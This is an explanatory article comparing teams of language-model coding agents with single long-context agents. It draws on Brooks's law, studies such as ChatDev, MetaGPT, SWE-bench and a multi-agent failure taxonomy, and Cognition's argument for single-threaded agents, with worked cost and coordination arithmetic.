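# Teams of language-model agents versus single long-context agents in software work, 2023 to 2026

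## Brooks's law and the parts of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool such as a file editor or a test runner, reads the result and decides on the next step. Since 2023 developers have used agents to write software. Some give the whole job to a single agent, which keeps everything it has read and done in one continuing conversation. Others divide the job among an agent team, which is two or more agents working on parts of the same task, each in its own conversation. A team can work on several parts at once, and no member's conversation has to hold the whole job. However, the parts have to fit together afterwards, and possibly no member has seen all of them.

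Managers of human programmers faced that problem in the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks ran the development of Operating System/360, the system software for a line of IBM computers. Over 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. It came late, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly for its first few releases, and Brooks wrote the book to try to explain why.

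### Why more programmers can mean a later program

The man-month of the title is the unit in which managers estimated work, and Brooks's complaint is that it treats people and months as interchangeable. Ten people for one month cost the same as one person for ten, but they get the same amount done only if they never need to talk to each other, as in reaping wheat. Adding people doesn't speed up a task whose steps have to follow one another. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned, and he thought much of debugging was sequential too.

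Most programming lies somewhere between. A manager can divide it, but the division creates work of its own. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan, and nobody can do part of that learning for someone else, so training grows in proportion to the number of workers. Communication grows faster. If every part needs coordinating with every other part, *n* workers have

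n(n − 1)/2

channels between them: each worker can talk to n − 1 others, and the division by two avoids counting each pair twice. Two workers have 1 channel, four have 6 and sixteen have 120. Going from four workers to sixteen therefore multiplies the hands by 4 and the channels by 20.

The formula n(n − 1)/2 counts possible channels, so it is better read as a ceiling on how many a team uses, and tightly connected work comes close to it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged every message in 1,902 runs of coding agents on small Python tasks, mostly in teams of up to eight with a few of sixteen. Direct messages at first grew almost with the square of the team size, but much of that growth came from a round of introductions early in each run, and it levelled off in the largest teams, where agents turned to broadcasts. Messaging also depended heavily on the task. When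 each agent held a piece of one shared specification, nearly every agent wrote to every other. When sixteen agents each owned one step of a processing chain, the average agent had a direct-message link to 0.28 of its fifteen colleagues.

Brooks also works through an example of adding people halfway through a project. Three people are supposed to finish a twelve-man-month job in four months, but they reach the first monthly milestone after two. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the three veterans spends the third month training them, which uses up three unplanned man-months, while the other two veterans complete two man-months of work. That leaves seven man-months for five people to do in one month. Redividing the job into five parts instead of three adds to that total, because it wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing.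 Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

Brooks's conclusion depends on that last step more than it seems to. The three veterans alone would have finished after five months, while five people with seven man-months to go would finish after about 4.4 months. The newcomers bring no gain only if the re-division and extra testing add roughly three more man-months, and Brooks puts no figure on either. He acknowledged the simplification, introducing his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) reports that twenty years later he still called it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". It also cites a British study in which about half the managers of badly overrunning projects had tried adding staff anyway.

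### One designer, many hands

Brooks worried more about a system losing its conceptual integrity than about it being late. A design has conceptual integrity when every part reflects the same ideas and trade-offs, as if one person had thought of it all. Brooks considered this the most important property of a system's design, and he would rather leave out a good feature than include one that didn't fit. He concluded that a design has to come from one mind, or from a very few minds that agree.

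Brooks's main evidence is a decision he regretted about who should write the external specifications for OS/360, which described what users would see. The manager of the architects had 10 good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and promised to meet the schedule. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, the quality was much lower, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one case, told by the man in charge, and there is no way to know how the 10 would have done. It is still useful because using the larger team lowered quality without saving any of the time the architects had asked for.

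To build a large system with only a few designers, Brooks adopted Harlan Mills's proposal for a surgical team. One person, the surgeon, writes the specification, design, code and documentation, and nine others assist. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon is free to ignore the advice. A tester writes test cases, a toolsmith maintains the tools, and a "language lawyer" finds neat ways to express difficult things in the programming language. An editor, a clerk, an administrator and two secretaries handle the rest. In a conventional pair, each programmer designs and writes half, and they have to negotiate wherever the halves meet. The surgeon and copilot don't have to negotiate because both know the whole system and the surgeon makes the decisions.

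For larger projects, Brooks wanted many such teams under a single system architect, so that only 20 surgeons would need to coordinate on a 200-person project. By the channel formula, this reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 190. There was little evidence for surgical teams when he wrote. He cites a single small trial, which went extremely well.

Brooks was much less sure how much each programmer ought to know. On OS/360, programmers were meant to know everything, so each got a copy of the project workbook, which held all the specifications and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and around 150 changed pages arrived every day for filing. David Parnas, then at Carnegie-Mellon University, argued that programmers work best when they do *not* see the insides of parts other than their own. Brooks objected that this only works if somebody has defined every interface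 (the set of rules by which one part of a program uses another) completely and precisely, and he called dependence on that "a recipe for disaster". By the 1995 anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month* he had changed his mind, and he titled one section "Parnas Was Right, and I Was Wrong about Information Hiding".

### How a coding agent works

Agent developers face a literal form of the workbook problem, because a language model can read only the text in its context window.

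*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, executes the tools and assembles its input text. The smallest harness in the study, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line.

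Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a command that runs the test. The harness executes the command, appends the call and its output to the text, and sends everything back to the model. After receiving the error message, the model calls a tool to open a file, and after receiving the file, it proposes an edit. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the agent's trace.

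In this basic form, the model keeps no memory of the job between calls except what the harness sends again. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a trace nears the window's limit, many harnesses apply compaction, which replaces the trace with a shorter summary that the agent continues from. The agent loses any information the summary leaves out, unless it finds that information again in the files. Models also tend to perform worse as the context fills up, even well inside the limit, a decline known as context rot.

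Long traces also cost money. If a job takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the trace ends at 200,000 tokens. But every step sends the whole trace again, so the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens in total. Four agents doing 25 steps each would process about 2.6 million in total. Many providers store the repeated part and charge less for it, so the saving in money is smaller. The number of tokens a single agent processes thus also grows quadratically, with the length of its trace. Dividing the work reduces that number only if the four agents don't each have to read the same files and then explain themselves to one another at length.

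### What a subagent sees

In one common kind of agent team, an orchestrator agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It starts each subagent through an ordinary tool call, giving it its own context and a message describing its job. Support for subagents varies among the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Aider has a single agent by design, while Claude Code lets developers nest agents within agents.

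A subagent typically starts with its standing instructions, its tools and the orchestrator's message, and it can usually open the project's files. Unless the orchestrator passes them on, it does not have the user's conversation, the reasons behind the plan, the approaches the orchestrator tried and dropped, or the other subagents' traces. If the user mentioned an hour ago that all prices are in pence, and the orchestrator's message leaves that out, the subagent has to infer it from the code or guess. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator usually gets a final report and the changed files, but not the trace showing the many small decisions the subagent made.

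Destefanis and Aste made this narrowness explicit in their chained task. Each agent's prompt contained the name and signature of the function the team had to deliver, the full input and output rules for that agent's own step, and the name of the file to produce. Of the other steps, it named at most the one immediately before. The prompt left out the length of the chain, the agent's position in it and what the other steps did. The agents could in principle learn all of this by messaging each other.

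### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Programmers who work in parallel normally each edit their own copy of the code and combine the copies later with a version-control tool such as Git. To combine two copies, the tool compares each with the version they both started from. If only one programmer changed a passage, the tool keeps that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, it stops and reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve.

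The tool compares lines of text, though, and does not check what the program is meant to do. Suppose one agent changes a function to return prices in pence instead of pounds and updates every existing call. Meanwhile, another agent writes a new invoice page in a separate file that calls the same function and expects pounds. The merge succeeds because no lines overlap, and each agent's tests pass on its own copy. The combined program overcharges by a factor of one hundred, and nobody finds out until something runs both changes together.

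Brooks described the same thing among people. An OS/360 programmer might make a function slower after checking that programs rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major component that depends on its speed. Destefanis and Aste recorded a very clear case among agents. They split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight agents, one step each, and all ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or once at the end. (Three amounts of 0.333 come to 0.99 if the program rounds each one to two decimal places, and to 1.00 if it rounds only the sum.) The rounding rule affected how two agents' steps fit together, but neither agent was responsible for it. The teams discussed rounding in every run and still never agreed on it. Ten runs with one model is a small sample, but ten failures over the same question are hard to attribute to chance, and letting the two agents communicate was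 evidently not enough to settle it.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have an interest in divided work that goes beyond software. Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem by dividing it into small questions, answered by workers who each see little of the whole. HCH, Paul Christiano's idealised version, is a tree in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can call on further copies in the same way. Proponents hope to get trustworthy answers to questions too large for any one person to check by building them from steps small enough to check. This only works if the separate pieces of work fit together correctly.

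### What a fair comparison must control

To measure how much dividing the work reduces success, an experimenter has to keep track of what each agent knows. If a single agent reads the full specification while two teammates read half each, the team has more agents, but each has less information. Either difference could cause a drop in success. Separating the two effects requires another condition, such as two agents who both have the full specification and still have to produce parts that fit together.

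The experimenter also has to count total computation. Four agents that each use as many tokens as the single agent use four times as many in total, and the single agent might have used those extra tokens for more testing or a second attempt. Success rates don't measure this difference. Destefanis and Aste found that two runs passing the same tests could differ severalfold in tokens. Some of the extra computation contributed very little. When they put eight agents on a specification with only four parts, the four agents that held no part sent 62% of all the messages, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything. Matching elapsed time doesn't equalize computation either, since agents working in parallel can finish sooner and still use more.

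## 2023 to early 2025: simulated software companies and the first audit of their failures

The first well-known agent teams for software copied the organisation chart of a software company. In 2023 several research groups gave copies of one language model job titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester, and had them produce a small program together. The groups reported that their teams beat earlier systems, but none compared a team with a single agent with the same tools and budget, so it is hard to tell from their results how much the division of labour helped.

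### Two agents in conversation

*CAMEL* (2023), by Guohao Li and colleagues, supplied the basic unit, a conversation in which one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. Without guidance, two language models do this badly, swapping roles, repeating instructions or sending replies that contain no work. CAMEL addressed this with "inception prompting", which gives each agent detailed standing instructions before the conversation starts, covering the task, the agent's role, the rules of the exchange and the condition for stopping.

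Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, simulated a software company using such conversations. ChatDev handles a request in three phases (design, coding and testing), which it splits into five subtasks, and two agents work through each subtask by talking to each other. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which uses ChatDev, lists seven roles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. If a user asks for a game of Gomoku (five-in-a-row), two executives first agree on a design. A programmer then writes the code and fills in any parts left blank, a reviewer reads it and suggests changes, and a tester runs it and reports the errors. A subtask ends after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation.

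ChatDev's agents keep the conversation within a phase but pass only the solution to the next phase. Qian and colleagues designed it this way because context windows were short in 2023 and because they thought the rest of the conversation would distract the agents. Like a subagent, the programmer therefore receives a design without the discussion behind it, and may, for example, add an undo button that the executives had already rejected.

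ChatDev partly addresses missing information by letting the assistant reverse the roles before answering and ask the instructor for a detail, such as the exact name of a library the code depends on. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination" because they use "hallucination" for code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't do what the user asked. When they switched it off, ChatDev's overall quality score (explained below) fell from 0.40 to 0.31.

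### A drawing program goes through MetaGPT

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, thought the problem was free conversation between agents. They compared it to Chinese whispers, in which a message gets distorted as players pass it along. Their agents instead exchange documents in fixed formats, following the kind of standard procedure a real company might use. Each agent publishes its documents to a shared pool, subscribes to the kinds its role needs, and starts work once all of those have arrived.

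Their worked example begins with a one-sentence request for a Python program with a graphical interface for drawing images. The product manager turns this into a requirements document with goals, user stories and a survey of competing products. The architect reads that document, chooses a standard Python library for building windows, lists four files to write, and defines the program's classes and the order in which they call one another. The project manager then makes each file a separate task.

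Next, the engineer writes the files. Hong and colleagues print one of them, `color_picker.py`, which defines a button that opens a colour-selection window and stores the user's choice. In the full version of MetaGPT, the engineer also runs the code and can try up to three times to repair it if a test fails. Finally, the quality-assurance engineer writes further tests. One checks that the initial colour is black, and another sets the colour to white and reads it back. The finished product is a window titled "Drawing App".

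In the printed requirements document, "the boss" wants a colour meter, which displays the colour value of whatever is under the mouse, and the competing products surveyed are all colour pickers. The architect then designs a colour meter and writes, under the heading for anything unclear, that the requirement is clear. But the captions and the final screenshot show a drawing program, so Hong and colleagues most likely mixed up documents from two projects. A real mistake of this kind in the requirements document would pass the engineer's check, because the engineer compares the code with that document and the design.

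The printed tests contain a smaller slip of the same sort. A comment suggests moving the colour-picker class to another file, "let's say color_picker.py", where the engineer had already put it. The line that imports the class from that file is commented out, so the printed test file would stop with an error if run on its own. The tester seems not to have known where the code was, even though the agents had a fixed procedure and a shared pool of documents.

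### What the first evaluations compared

Qian and colleagues evaluated ChatDev on 1,200 short software requests in areas such as games, education and office work. They compared it with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that wrote the whole program in one step, and with MetaGPT. All three systems used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

| System | Programs with no blanks left in the code | Programs that run | Quality score | Tokens per program | Seconds per program |
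|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 50% | 36% | 0.14 | 7,183 | 16 |
| MetaGPT | 48% | 41% | 0.15 | 29,279 | 154 |
| ChatDev | 56% | 88% | 0.40 | 22,949 | 148 |

The quality score is the product of the share of programs with no placeholder code, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code matches the request in meaning. For ChatDev this is 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 0.40. The third number is between 0.76 and 0.80 for every system, so ChatDev's lead comes almost entirely from producing programs that run. None of the three numbers measures whether a running program works correctly, so a chess game that let pawns move backwards could get full marks. However, human judges comparing pairs of programs preferred ChatDev's to GPT-Engineer's 90% of the time, and GPT-4 as a judge preferred them 77% of the time.

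GPT-Engineer is a weak stand-in for a single agent because it wrote its program once, without running or revising it, and used less than a third of ChatDev's tokens. When Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev straight after the first round of coding, before its tester could run the code, 77% of the programs already ran, so testing does not seem to explain why ChatDev won. Removing the role descriptions from the agents' instructions hurt the results more than any other change they tried, and only 58% of programs ran without them.

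Those role descriptions contained useful advice. One told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. But a single agent could have received the same advice, so the experiment shows that the instructions mattered and leaves open whether using several agents did. It also gives some reason to doubt the value of the discussion, since code review took up more of the conversation than any other activity and raised the quality score only from 0.369 to 0.372.

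Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 and reported larger successes. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, at the first attempt, and 87.7% of MBPP, a similar set of 427. Their HumanEval baseline for GPT-4 alone was OpenAI's published score of 67%, but GPT-4 scored higher in their own tests, which they reported in an appendix. It solved 72% when they simply sent it the exercise, and 81.2% when a small script extracted the code from its reply.

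That removes most of the 19-point gap. Letting the engineer run and repair its code accounted for another 4.2 points, so without that step MetaGPT would score about 81.7%, half a point above GPT-4 with the script. The product manager, the architect and their documents seem to have added almost nothing here. This isn't very surprising, since each exercise asks for a single function, which leaves little work to divide among agents.

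Hong and colleagues' other test used tasks closer to real software. They wrote 70 requests, mostly for small games and data tools, and compared systems on seven of them. A person rated each program from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, while general-purpose agent systems such as AutoGPT got a 1 on every task. MetaGPT used 31,255 tokens per program against ChatDev's 19,292, and it wrote about three times as much code.

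On two tasks they also removed roles, the closest either group came to a single-agent control. The engineer alone scored 1.0, needed ten manual corrections and cost $0.92. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the score to 4.0 and the cost to $1.39, and reduced the corrections to 2.5. But removing the architect also removed the design step, because nobody asked the lone engineer to write requirements and a design before coding, although one agent can do all three in turn. The comparison is therefore good evidence for planning before coding, though it covers only two tasks.

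Each group also found that its own system was much better than the other's. MetaGPT won clearly in the tests by Hong and colleagues, whereas human judges preferred ChatDev's programs 88% of the time in the tests by Qian and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and measures, any of which might explain the reversal. The rankings were too fragile to establish whether documents or dialogue coordinate agents better. Qian and colleagues acknowledged that their agents tended to implement simple logic, that the technology suited prototypes better than complex real applications, and that several agents used more tokens and time than one.

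### More than a thousand agents

In 2024 ChatDev's authors turned to the question of whether a larger team would do better. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) presents MacNet, a system that arranges agents in a graph, where the links determine who passes work to whom. It worked with over a thousand agents, and irregular graphs did better than regular ones. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, which has the general form

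performance = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the size of the team (or its logarithm), L is the ceiling, x₀ is the point of fastest growth, and k determines how steep the growth is. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens just below L. In the flat part, each new agent still uses tokens but improves the result very little.

This finding is compatible with Brooks's law because the two concern different kinds of work. The MacNet paper speculates that larger teams do better because more considerations come up as the agents reflect on a piece of work and refine it. Brooks was worried about people who build different parts that later have to fit together. Agents that take turns improving one thing avoid much of that problem, but their results raise the question of how well a single-agent baseline would do if it revised its own work as many times.

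*Cognitive Cells* (2026) summarizes other research on the number of agents, which has had mixed results. Generating many answers and taking a vote improves performance fairly broadly, but additional model calls don't always help. Debate between agents helps in some settings but fails to beat a well-tuned single model in others.

### SWE-bench and the move away from role-play

ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs from scratch. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in October 2023, tested work closer to a programmer's ordinary job. Each of its 2,294 cases pairs a bug report or feature request from one of twelve open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The system under test receives the report or request and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own change.

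The system succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, so the system can't succeed by fixing one feature and breaking another.

SWE-bench therefore measured whether software worked, which ChatDev's quality score didn't. It also changed which skills were useful. The existing code already determines most of the design and style, so a simulated product manager has little to do. Much of the difficulty is finding the few relevant lines in a large project.

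Two notable systems of 2024, SWE-agent and Devin, did not simulate a company. John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent as a single agent and focused on its tools, which were a file viewer that showed a limited number of lines at a time, search commands with short outputs, and an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, up from a previous best of 3.8%. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) groups it with other coding agents that appeared around the same time as Devin, a commercial agent from Cognition, which later criticised multi-agent frameworks. The paper attributes much of these agents' ability to their use of testing and program-analysis tools.

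*Agentless* (2024) removed the agent as well, replacing its loop with three fixed steps. It locates the code that needs to change, has the model write possible repairs, then checks them and selects one. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, it fixed 96 problems (32%) at $0.70 per problem, the best result among open-source systems at the time. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models.

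Agentless also divides its work, so its results don't show that one long context is better. The model call that writes the repair receives mainly the passages that the first step selected. But the steps run in order and pass along a small, well-defined set of places to edit, so no two workers make design decisions at the same time. Bug reports also suit this approach because a repair often changes only a few lines. Agentless gives good reason to doubt that small software jobs need agents with job titles and discussions, but it is weaker evidence about large new programs.

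These scores are now only of historical interest. The standard test later became SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that at least 59.4% of 138 problems models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

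### Fourteen ways to fail

By early 2025 there were many agent teams but no systematic account of what went wrong in them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They first published the paper in March 2025 and had expanded it considerably by October, when its collection held more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance.

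Their categories came from reading 150 traces closely with the help of expert annotators. To check that the definitions were clear, several annotators labelled the same traces independently, and Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.50, or 0.88. The annotators' actual kappa was also 0.88, which is high. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The definitions are therefore quite reliable, but the exact percentages below depend on a somewhat less reliable labeller.

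| Group | Failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step that is already finished | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
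| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking it incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking it only partly, or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

In one case of disobeyed requirements, a user asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard chess notation, but ChatDev delivered one that required coordinate pairs. In a case of withheld information, one agent kept trying to log in to a phone account with the wrong kind of username, while the other agent had access to the rule about usernames but didn't mention it.

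Most of these failures don't require a team. A single agent can repeat a step, drift off the task or fail to test its work. Only three of the fourteen types require other agents or assigned roles by definition: ignoring another agent's input, withholding information and disobeying a role. Together they make up 4.2% of the total.

But 4.2% surely underestimates the share of failures that coordination *caused*. The labels describe what a reader can see in a trace, such as an agent repeating a finished step, but the agent may have repeated it because it wasn't told that another agent had done it. Withheld information is also hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that an agent knew and left out. And some coordination failures, such as the invoice teams' unsettled rounding rule, don't fit the labels well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026),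 a more recent taxonomy, allows several labels for one failure because a failure can have several interacting causes.

The audit also measured how often programs were correct. ChatDev got 33.3% right on a set of small programming tasks, while the ChatDev paper had reported that 88% of the system's programs ran. The tasks and models were different, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that many of ChatDev's programs ran without doing what the user had asked.

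### Weak models or badly designed teams

A natural reply to the audit is that it describes poor models and careless engineering, and that the failures would disappear as both improved. Some evidence supports this. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for testing agent teams, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a framework that begins by asking a model to recruit a team and list its members in a prescribed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, formatting errors caused between 22% and 57% of the failures, depending on the set of questions. A stronger model would presumably get the format right. (The questions were about science, general knowledge and mathematics rather than software. A single agent wouldn't have needed to recruit anyone in the first place, so these errors were partly a cost of having a team.)

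*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that carry out diagnostic investigations and compared three models. Gemini-3-Flash, a newer Google model, had consistently fewer failures than the other two and made more accurate diagnoses. The paper's overall percentages are less useful than this comparison because they match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal place, so they are probably not an independent measurement.

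Cemri and colleagues can answer the point about models with an experiment that kept the model fixed and changed the team. ChatDev started at 25.0% on a version of their programming tasks. Rewriting the instructions so that, among other things, only the senior agent in a conversation could end it raised the score to 34.4%. A separate change, which let work return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, raised it to 40.6%.

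So the arrangement of the team appears to matter even when the model stays the same. But the improvement is modest. The three percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 correct programs out of 32, and with a sample this small, the difference could partly be luck. The second change also gives the agents more rounds to find mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better instructions alone would not be enough. They compared agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can still fail together if the organisation is badly designed.

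The experiment partly supports the other half of the reply, since better design did recover some of the failures. But it can't show why ChatDev still got nearly 60% of the programs wrong after the more successful change. Dividing the work may have been to blame, or the model may have been unable to write a correct chess program under any arrangement. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't give the same tasks to a single agent with the same model, tools and budget. Its abstract states that agent teams often gain very little over single agents on popular benchmarks, but that is the motivation for the study, not a finding. Researchers began to add a single-agent condition in later experiments such as CooperBench.

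## June 2025: Cognition's case for one writer and Anthropic's case for parallel researchers

Three months after the first version of that audit, two companies that sell agents published seemingly opposite advice, though their agents did different work. On 12 June 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build agent teams. On 13 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a team of agents that searches for information, which it already offered to customers, and reported that the team did far better than a single agent.

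### The bird and the background

Walden Yan, one of Cognition's founders, wrote the company's article, *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He objected in particular to OpenAI's Swarm and Microsoft's AutoGen, libraries that encourage developers to build agent teams. His main example is a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes.

An orchestrator assigns one subagent the moving background, with its pipes and hit boxes (the areas the game uses to detect collisions), and another the bird. The first subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent has to combine the two.

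Yan thinks that also sending each subagent the user's original request would not be enough to fix the problem in real use. By the time the orchestrator divides the job, it has probably exchanged several messages with the user and probably run some tools, and any detail from those steps could change what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore to share context, and to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages".

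Even if both subagents receive everything that happened before they started, the bird and the background can still come out in different visual styles. Both subagents know the game is Flappy Bird, but they work at the same time and can't see each other's work. This leads to Yan's second principle, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". An implicit decision is an unstated choice of style, interface or behaviour that comes with an action. For example, a subagent told only to make a bird chooses a style for the whole game when it draws the bird in chunky pixels.

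The Mario background and the clash of styles need different remedies. The orchestrator had the user's choice of game in its context and could have passed it on. But no one had chosen an art style when the subagents started, so even a perfect handover would have left it out. Someone has to choose the style before the subagents start, or the subagents need access to each other's choices while they work.

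### How often twenty choices agree

Some arithmetic shows why small disagreements might matter so much. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose two agents work in parallel and their parts depend on the same 20 implicit decisions, such as units, names and what to do with an empty input. If the agents independently make compatible choices on each one with probability *p*, the chance that all 20 match is *p*²⁰:

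0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So two agents that agree 95% of the time on each decision would produce fully consistent work only about 36% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole job, they would need to agree on each decision about 99.7% of the time. Larger jobs contain more decisions, and with 100 of them, agents that agree 99% of the time on each would produce fully consistent work only about 37% of the time.

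It also helps if the agents make fewer decisions separately. If the orchestrator settles 15 of the 20 in advance and both agents comply, only five remain, and 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. That is nearly as good as raising *p* to 0.99 for all 20, which is a good reason to write a careful specification before dividing the work.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic. It counts every mismatch as a failure, even though a bird in the wrong style can still fly. It also treats the decisions as independent, but two agents that both follow the conventions of an existing project will tend to agree on many of them. A single agent can be inconsistent too, by contradicting a choice it made 200 steps earlier. The calculation therefore can't predict how much a real team's success rate would drop.

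### One continuous context

Yan recommends a single-threaded agent by default, which does the subtasks in turn within one continuous context. It builds the background and then draws the bird with the background's code already in its context. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, jxnl.co's account of a session with Yan, describes the same idea as a sequence of subagents, each with the previous one's full history in its context. In both versions, no two agents make decisions at the same time, and that rule matters more here than the number of agents.

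For tasks that overflow the context window, Yan proposes using a second model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. He warns that this is hard to get right, and that even a good compressor will eventually hit a limit. Cognition trained a smaller model for the job.

The compressor brings back part of the problem that Yan wanted to avoid, because it has to predict which details will matter later, as an orchestrator does when it writes to a subagent. But if the summary omits the art style, the agent can still look at the finished background, which a subagent can't do when the background doesn't exist yet.

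Yan supports his argument with two kinds of existing system. In one, developers had a large model explain a code change in words and a small model rewrite the file, because many models in 2024 were bad at writing edits in the required format. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the explanation. By June 2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one action. This is reasonable evidence that handovers lose information, though some of the errors may have happened because the second model was weaker. It isn't evidence about parallel work, because the two models worked in turn.

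Yan's other example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In June 2025 its main agent never worked in parallel with a subagent, and usually gave subagents questions to answer instead of code to write. Yan attributes this to subagents lacking the context to do much more than answer a well-defined question. The main agent still benefits because the subagent's searching doesn't fill up its trace. Anthropic's documentation from 2026 still describes a built-in subagent, Explore, that can search and read code but can't edit it. These restrictions are evidence of what Claude Code's designers thought was safe, though they may have been too cautious.

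Yan's article is a developer's account of what had gone wrong, and it gives no success rates, costs or numbers of failed runs. His claim that collaborating agents in 2025 produced only fragile systems is much broader than his examples support. He expected this fragility to be temporary. Human programmers resolve conflicting changes by talking, which requires a good idea of what the other person does and doesn't know. Yan thought agents would acquire this skill as they got better at communicating with people, and Cognition did revise its advice in 2026.

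### What it costs to share every trace

If agents in a team need each other's full traces, the most direct solution is to send every agent everything. The trouble is that a model processes its whole context again at every step. Suppose *n* agents each take *s* steps, and each step adds *t* tokens. If they keep separate traces, the team processes

n × t × s(s + 1)/2

tokens in total. If every agent also receives every other agent's steps as they happen, each context grows *n* times as fast, and the total becomes

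n² × t × s(s + 1)/2

The table uses the figures from the earlier example, 25 steps per agent and 2,000 tokens per step.

| Agents | Tokens processed, separate traces | Tokens processed, all traces shared | Final length of each shared context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 million | 0.65 million | 50,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 100,000 |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 10.4 million | 200,000 |
| 8 | 5.2 million | 41.6 million | 400,000 |
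| 16 | 10.4 million | 166.4 million | 800,000 |

Doubling the number of agents doubles the total tokens processed if each agent reads only its own trace, and quadruples it if every agent reads every trace. Anthropic's research system had a context window of 200,000 tokens in 2025, so four agents sharing their full traces would already have filled it.

The larger teams in the table also do more work in total. If the job stays at 100 steps, four agents sharing everything process 10.4 million tokens, compared with 10.1 million for one agent working alone. Full sharing thus cancels the reduction in tokens from dividing the work, leaving only the advantage of finishing sooner.

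Even then, two agents acting at the same moment can make conflicting choices, because an agent can see another's action only after it happens. Yan's ideal is for every action to take account of every other, which, strictly speaking, is possible only if the actions happen one at a time.

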